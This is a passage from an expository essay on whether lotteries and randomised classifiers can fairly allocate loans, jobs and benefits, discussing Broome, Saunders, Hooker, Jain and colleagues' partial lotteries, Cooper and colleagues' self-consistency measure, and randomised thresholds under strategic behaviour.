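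Brad Hooker objected that weighted lotteries are unfair when claims are very unequal. If one patient would die without a medicine and another would only lose a finger, it would be very unfair for the second to win it in a lottery. Saunders (2009), in *A defence of weighted lotteries in life saving cases*, answers other critics and argues that weighted lotteries remain a fair option. Hooker's example still seems decisive against giving every claim a chance, however weak the claim, but it allows a lottery among people whose claims are close.

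Loans fit the theory less well than kidneys because a lender can often offer two equally placed applicants half the amount each, or charge both a higher interest rate to cover the risk. The lender should have a reason for rejecting both options before it draws lots.

### Lotteries for scarce resources

Jain and colleagues apply Broome's argument to jobs, medical treatment and public benefits that organisations hand out with the help of machine learning. They add that predictions are uncertain, so a model's ranking of people is partly wrong. An organisation that uses a fixed cutoff treats the ranking as exact, which always disadvantages the people whom the model underrates.

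One proposal for meeting Hooker's objection is a partial lottery. Suppose 100 people apply for 25 places. The top 12 or 13 get places outright. The next 25 or so enter a weighted lottery for the remaining places, and nobody ranked below them gets a place.

The test used Swiss records from 2003, and the aim was to give job-search help to people who would otherwise stay unemployed for at least a year. In the data, 44% of people stayed unemployed that long. Among the quarter with the highest predictions, the share was about 63%, averaged over three types of model. The partial lottery lowered it by 0.8%. A lottery giving everyone an equal chance would have brought it back to about 44%, so the result depends heavily on whom the lottery includes.

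In another version, Jain and colleagues trained 11 models on different samples of the data. People whom all 11 placed in the top quarter got help outright. Anyone whom only some of the models placed there entered a lottery, weighted by the number of models in their favour. The last two columns give the share of people chosen who did stay unemployed for at least a year:

| Type of model | Places allocated by lottery | People in the lottery | Highest predictions | With lottery |
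|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 14% | 7% | 63.1% | 62.9% |
| Random forest | 32% | 15% | 64.3% | 64.1% |
| Decision tree | 74% | 39% | 62.9% | 61.5% |

The lottery lowered the success rate only slightly because the models predicted similar prospects for the people in it. With the random forests, it decided almost a third of the places and lowered the rate by 0.2 percentage points. These results come from one dataset in which prediction was fairly poor. If a model could reliably separate strong claims from weak ones, fewer claims would be in doubt and the case for a lottery would be weaker.

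### Whether a fixed model is less arbitrary

A lender's fixed model gives an applicant the same answer every time, but that answer may still depend on chance, because it may depend on which data happened to be in the training set. Cooper, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction*, measured how often this happens. They resampled the training data 101 times, trained a model on each sample, and compared the models' predictions for the same people. They repeated this for ten divisions of the data into training and test sets.

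Their measure, self-consistency, is the probability that two of the models agree about a person. If $B_1$ of the $B$ models predict "yes" and $B_0$ predict "no", it is

$$1-\frac{2B_0B_1}{B(B-1)}.$$

Self-consistency equals 1 if all the models agree and about 0.5 if they split evenly. For random forests on COMPAS, about half the defendants in the test data had a self-consistency below 0.7, so at least 19 of the 101 models disagreed with the majority. For nearly a quarter of defendants, the models split almost evenly. If a court used one of these models, its predictions for those defendants would depend almost entirely on chance in the sampling.

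The problem was much smaller on a census income dataset, where at most five of the 101 models differed from the rest in their predictions for most people, though predictions varied more for men than for women. On COMPAS, predictions varied by almost the same amount for the racial groups that Cooper and colleagues compared. How arbitrary a fixed model is therefore depends heavily on the data and the type of model, and a developer can find out by retraining it.

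If the models split evenly about someone, a single fixed model amounts to a lottery that the developer held once, unintentionally, during training. Saunders argues that a coin can settle a dispute fairly even after it has landed, provided nobody knows which side is up, so he would not object to this lottery merely because it is already over. By that standard, a hashed rule is also a fair lottery between people with equal claims if nobody could have predicted whom it would favour. Saunders also accepts "natural lotteries", which use some accident of the world instead of a coin, but only if they don't favour anyone predictably. Living near a good school fails this test, because richer parents can buy a house there. The last two digits of an applicant's income would probably pass, unless applicants learned about the rule and adjusted the figure.

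The accidental lottery has two defects that a deliberate one can avoid. Nobody chose the odds, so they may bear little relation to people's claims, and the result is permanent. Creel and Deborah Hellman raised the related concern in 2022 that if many organisations rely on the same arbitrary rule, it shuts the same people out everywhere. Jain and colleagues take up this concern and cite a 2023 report that over 60% of the Fortune 100, the largest US companies by revenue, used the same supplier of automated hiring tools.

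Suppose five employers each interview a quarter of the same 100 applicants, who are all equally good. If all five use the same fixed ranking, 75 applicants get no interviews. If each employer instead holds its own lottery, the expected number with no interviews is $100 \times 0.75^5$, about 24. The benefit is smaller when claims are unequal. In simulations by Jain and colleagues with more than two employers, a partial lottery lowered the expected success rate by about 2% and cut the share of people rejected everywhere by more than 20%.

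The draws have to be independent for this to work. If all five employers bought the same hashed rule, with the same constants, they would again reject the same 75 people.

Cooper and colleagues respond differently to the instability of single models, by taking a majority vote of the 101 models and declining to decide when self-consistency is below a set level, such as 0.75. On the census data, random forests were wrong about 17% of the time on average. With this method, the error rate was about 8% for the people on whom the vote decided and would have been close to 40% for the rest. But on COMPAS, nearly half of the random forests' cases would have fallen below 0.75. Using models that were themselves majority votes left fewer people without a decision but led to more errors.

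Someone still has to decide the remaining cases. A lender can have staff review them or ask for more documents, which seems better than a draw for a loan. But when there are 25 places for 100 people, a closer look may still leave more good candidates than places. Jain and colleagues also warn against relying on human inconsistency to spread outcomes fairly, because human biases often concentrate rejections on the same marginalised groups.

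### When applicants adapt to the rule

Fixed thresholds treat similar people even less alike when applicants can improve their scores. Suppose a loan is worth the effort of raising a credit score by up to 20 points, but no more. With a threshold of 700, someone at 680 makes the effort and gets the loan. Someone at 679 would need 21 points, so they don't try and don't get it. A one-point difference therefore determines both who gets the loan and who makes a large effort to get it.

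*Individual Fairness In Strategic Classification* proves that every fixed threshold has such a jump, except those so low that everyone can reach them. Some pair of applicants will violate the fairness condition, however weak it is, either in the decisions they receive or in what they spend. The theorem assumes that one score summarises each person and that any change in a person's data moves the score by at least a proportional amount.

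Drawing the threshold at random from a range removes the jump. If the lender draws it uniformly between 650 and 750, the applicant at 680 gets the loan whenever the threshold is 680 or lower, which has a probability of 30%. The applicant at 679 has a 29% chance. In general, if the threshold's probability density never exceeds $L$, two people whose scores differ by $\Delta$ have chances that differ by at most $L\Delta$. Here $L$ is 1/100 per point. A similar limit on the density keeps their expected costs close.

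The experiments compared the best fixed threshold with randomised ones. "Unfairness" is the largest difference in acceptance probability between any two people, divided by the distance between them:

| Dataset | Threshold | F1 score | Unfairness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credit scores | Fixed | 0.986 | 4.42 |
| Credit scores | Randomised, loosest limit | 0.986 | 1.00 |
| Credit scores | Randomised, strictest limit | 0.975 | 0.10 |
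| Law students | Fixed | 0.680 | 3.16 |
| Law students | Randomised, loosest limit | 0.587 | 0.56 |
| Law students | Randomised, strictest limit | 0.545 | 0.18 |

Randomising barely reduced performance on credit scores, but in predicting which law students would pass the bar exam, even the loosest limit lowered the F1 score by 0.09. Randomising alone did not consistently narrow gaps between groups. In the credit data, the gap in acceptance rates between Black and white applicants stayed at about 35 percentage points.

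The result also depends on when people learn the threshold. The analysis assumes they respond to the threshold the lender actually drew, so each draw has its own jump, and the guarantee covers only averages over many draws. If the lender draws 700 and announces it, the applicants at 679 and 680 are in the same position as before, except that they didn't know in advance where the threshold would fall.

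### Equal claims and group rates

The case for lotteries is about people with equal or nearly equal claims to something scarce. Randomised classifiers bring in chance for several reasons, and not all of them fit:

| Where the lender uses chance | Are the claims equal? | Why not accept everyone in the draw? |
|---|---|---|
| At the threshold, under a false positive cap | Yes, as far as the data show | The cap limits how many defaulters the lender may accept |
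| In group $a$ of the lending example | Yes, within the group | Group $a$'s rate must match group $b$'s |
| Between scorecards A and B | Not in general | Neither scorecard has a gap of exactly 0 |
| Ignoring the score, for equalised odds | No | Repayment is harder to predict in group $b$ |

Saunders's argument applies best to the false positive cap. The tied applicants look the same to the lender, and the cap makes acceptances scarce, much as a shortage of kidneys makes transplants scarce.

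In the lending example, once the lender has decided to accept 50% of group $a$, drawing lots is a fair way to choose among people with identical data. But the shortage exists only because of the parity constraint, and a fair draw does not help justify that constraint. The lender still has to justify it to the people who lose, for example by showing that past discrimination distorted the data about group $b$.

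With the two scorecards, chance decides the outcome for people on whom A and B disagree. The lottery among 11 models is similar, but Jain and colleagues used models all trained for the same task in the same way, so each was a reasonable guess at people's claims. Scorecard B makes twice as many errors as A, and the lender uses it half the time only because its gap has the opposite sign. An applicant whom B rejects and A would have accepted can fairly say that the lender had a better estimate and did not use it.

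The fit is worst for equalised odds. The lender knows that an applicant with a score of 810 is a better risk than one with a score of 600, but ignores this a third of the time. The first applicant has a much better chance overall, 73% against 7%, which is roughly in line with Broome's weighted lottery. But the weights come from the error rates in group $b$, not from the strength of anyone's claim. If the lender's predictions for group $b$ got worse, the 810 applicant's chance would fall too.

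The argument about exclusion applies to all four cases, because it doesn't depend on why a lender randomises. Someone with a 50% chance at each of five lenders will probably get a loan somewhere if the lenders draw independently. This gives some comfort to people who lose a draw, but a lender can't take credit for it unless other lenders decide separately.

None of these arguments extends to criminal justice, as Jain and colleagues themselves insist. A court has to judge each defendant on the facts, and defendants don't compete for a limited number of acquittals. Several experiments on randomised classifiers used the COMPAS data on defendants. They show how well the methods work, but even advocates of lotteries would not want the methods used in criminal justice.
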